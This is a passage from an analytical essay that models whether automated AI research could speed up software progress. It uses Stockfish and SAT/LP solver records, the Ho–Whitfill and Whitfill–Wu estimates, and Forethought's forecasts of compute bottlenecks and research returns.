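Extending the transformer's trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. No experiment in the comparison used more than 10^18 operations, so the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolation. If the trend holds, a few design changes account for most of the measured progress, and that progress grew because companies trained larger models. Estimates of r that attribute the whole gain to research effort would then be too high.

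The writer also suggests in the post that estimates of r may be too low. Earlier estimates assumed that language-model software became about 3 times more efficient each year, but the writer's best guess is now 10 times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Since r depends on the logarithm of this factor, the change roughly doubles it. The writer still leans against expecting an explosion, because of the need for computing power, but gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year.

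Forethought has several replies to the hardware objection. Better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Small experiments can also help predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A large supply of AI labour could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop the experiment once its result is clear.

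The chess record gives these replies only limited support. Stockfish's efficiency grew faster than processor speed between 2013 and 2021, so algorithms can outpace hardware. But volunteers were lending Fishtest far more machines by the end of that period, so the computing power for experiments grew much faster than the speed of a single processor.

### More labour on the same computers

Ho and Whitfill put a number on this problem. They treat research effort as a combination of computing power for experiments, K, and researchers' labour, L:

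effort = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

The exponents come from how AI companies divide their research spending between computing power and labour. A company that spends efficiently in a competitive market buys both until another dollar brings the same benefit from either. With this type of formula, the exponents then equal the shares of spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power's share is between 59% and 75%, or about two thirds.

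If K stays fixed and L doubles, effort rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Now suppose AI systems do all the research, so that labour grows in proportion to efficiency, A. The law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ/3 − β)

Progress speeds up only if λ/3 is larger than β, so r (λ/β) must exceed 3 instead of 1. Equivalently, r can be divided by three and compared with 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The top of their interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07, which is only slightly above the threshold.

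Forethought lowered r from 4 to 3 to account for the same shortage of experiments. Dividing r by three instead would have made its final estimate about 0.5 rather than 1.2. Much of the disagreement between the two forecasts is therefore about how much that shortage would hamper research.

The threefold cut can't be applied to Stockfish, because effort there is measured by the number of tests run on Fishtest, and those tests already consist largely of computing. If AI agents proposed a hundred times as many patches but volunteers lent no more machines, the number of tests could hardly rise. So a forecast in which only labour grows can't use Stockfish's r directly.

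For SAT and LP, effort means the number of authors, which is closer to labour. Dividing the published SAT estimate of 3.5 by three gives 1.2, but a smaller assumed speedup lowers the published estimate to between 1.8 and 2.2, and dividing that range by three gives 0.6 to 0.7. The right share for SAT may also differ from two thirds. In SATLUTION, language models accounted for only about a tenth of the cost, excluding the researchers' own time, and most of the rest went on running and testing the solvers.

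### Can labour replace computing power?

The formula with fixed exponents assumes a moderate degree of substitution, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

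Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should respond by using far more computing per employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, abundant labour can make up for fixed computing power, but if it is below 1, fixed computing power eventually limits research however much labour there is.

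Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model about whether labour can replace computing. When they counted computing power directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace computing fairly easily. They then counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. By this measure, research had become more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. The elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour would add nothing without more large experiments.

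Neither estimate is convincing. If the first version were right, adding training computation to the regression should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs under study, constant over the whole decade.

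No similar estimate exists for chess engines or solvers. Fishtest's records already include the number of games volunteers' machines played, and they could support one if they also included the hours developers worked.

### Many researchers at once

The law of motion sets no limit on how fast research can go, so with unlimited researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Automated AI research might multiply effort by orders of magnitude within a few years.

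With Stockfish's exponents, a millionfold rise in testing would multiply the pace of progress by about 220, so efficiency would double every few days instead of every year or two. But a patch must win its test games and join the main program before anyone can build on it, and a million times as many machines wouldn't speed up that sequence nearly as much. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative model by Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve. It avoids this problem but is harder to estimate.

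Yudkowsky used a chess game to argue that people combine their efforts badly. In 1999 Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from young chess stars. About 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably.

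He thought that science also gains surprisingly little from additional scientists, but he attributed this mostly to human limits. People can't copy a skill from one brain to another, and they have to explain their thoughts in words. AI systems might not share these limits, so λ could be higher for them than for people.

Forethought distinguishes between adding researchers and making them faster. It considers replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. In its simple model, the additional researchers make progress 2.8 times faster and the higher speed makes it 5.5 times faster. Speed helps more because a faster thinker doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together they speed up progress about 15-fold. The solver records can't be used to test this, since nobody has been able to speed up the developers.

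### A hundredfold rise in effort

The nearest precedent for a hundredfold rise in effort is the roughly thirtyfold increase in processors testing Stockfish after Fishtest began, which also brought better statistics. Otherwise effort has grown much more slowly:

| Field | Measure of effort | Observed rise | Time for a hundredfold rise at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fishtest runs | 10-fold in 11 years | 22 years |
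| SAT | Publishing authors | 6-fold in 21 years | 55 years |
| LP | Publishing authors | 4-fold in 20 years | 63 years |

In Forethought's scenario, research labour rises 900-fold as soon as AI systems take over the work. Labour on the solvers never grew by that much, and the difference in speed is even greater than the difference in size.

To see how much the choice of hypothesis matters, take the earlier worked case, where efficiency is growing at 50% a year with exponents close to Stockfish's, but let effort rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting value:

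| Assumption | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise in effort, stable exponent | 1.6 | 5.2 | 39 |
| Stable exponent | 6.4 | 81 | 1,190 |
| Stable exponent, but only labour rises | 2.1 | 11 | 115 |
| Exhaustion after a tenfold gain | 6.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Bursts that don't depend on effort | 1 to 3 | 1 to 9 | 9 to 2,200 |

The third row uses Ho and Whitfill's exponents, so a hundredfold rise in labour counts as a 4.6-fold rise in effort. In the last row, a new method triples efficiency once every five years on average, and nothing else raises it. The ranges cover the middle 80% of outcomes.

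In the first year, exhaustion and a stable exponent produce the same large acceleration, so someone who watched only that year might expect it to continue. Under exhaustion, however, the extra effort uses up the remaining tenfold gain in about 17 months, instead of more than eight years, and then progress stops.

Under the burst assumption, the extra effort achieves nothing, but a lucky series of discoveries could still produce as much progress in 20 years as under a stable exponent. If more effort made bursts more frequent, average progress would be closer to the stable-exponent forecast.

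For AI, Forethought assumes a ceiling much further away, between a million and 10^16 times the training efficiency of the first systems that can automate AI research. In its model, r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Forethought bases this range on rough comparisons with how efficiently people learn, and on guesses about how much better than human learning could be. On these assumptions, it gives a chance of about 60% that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it will compress at least ten.
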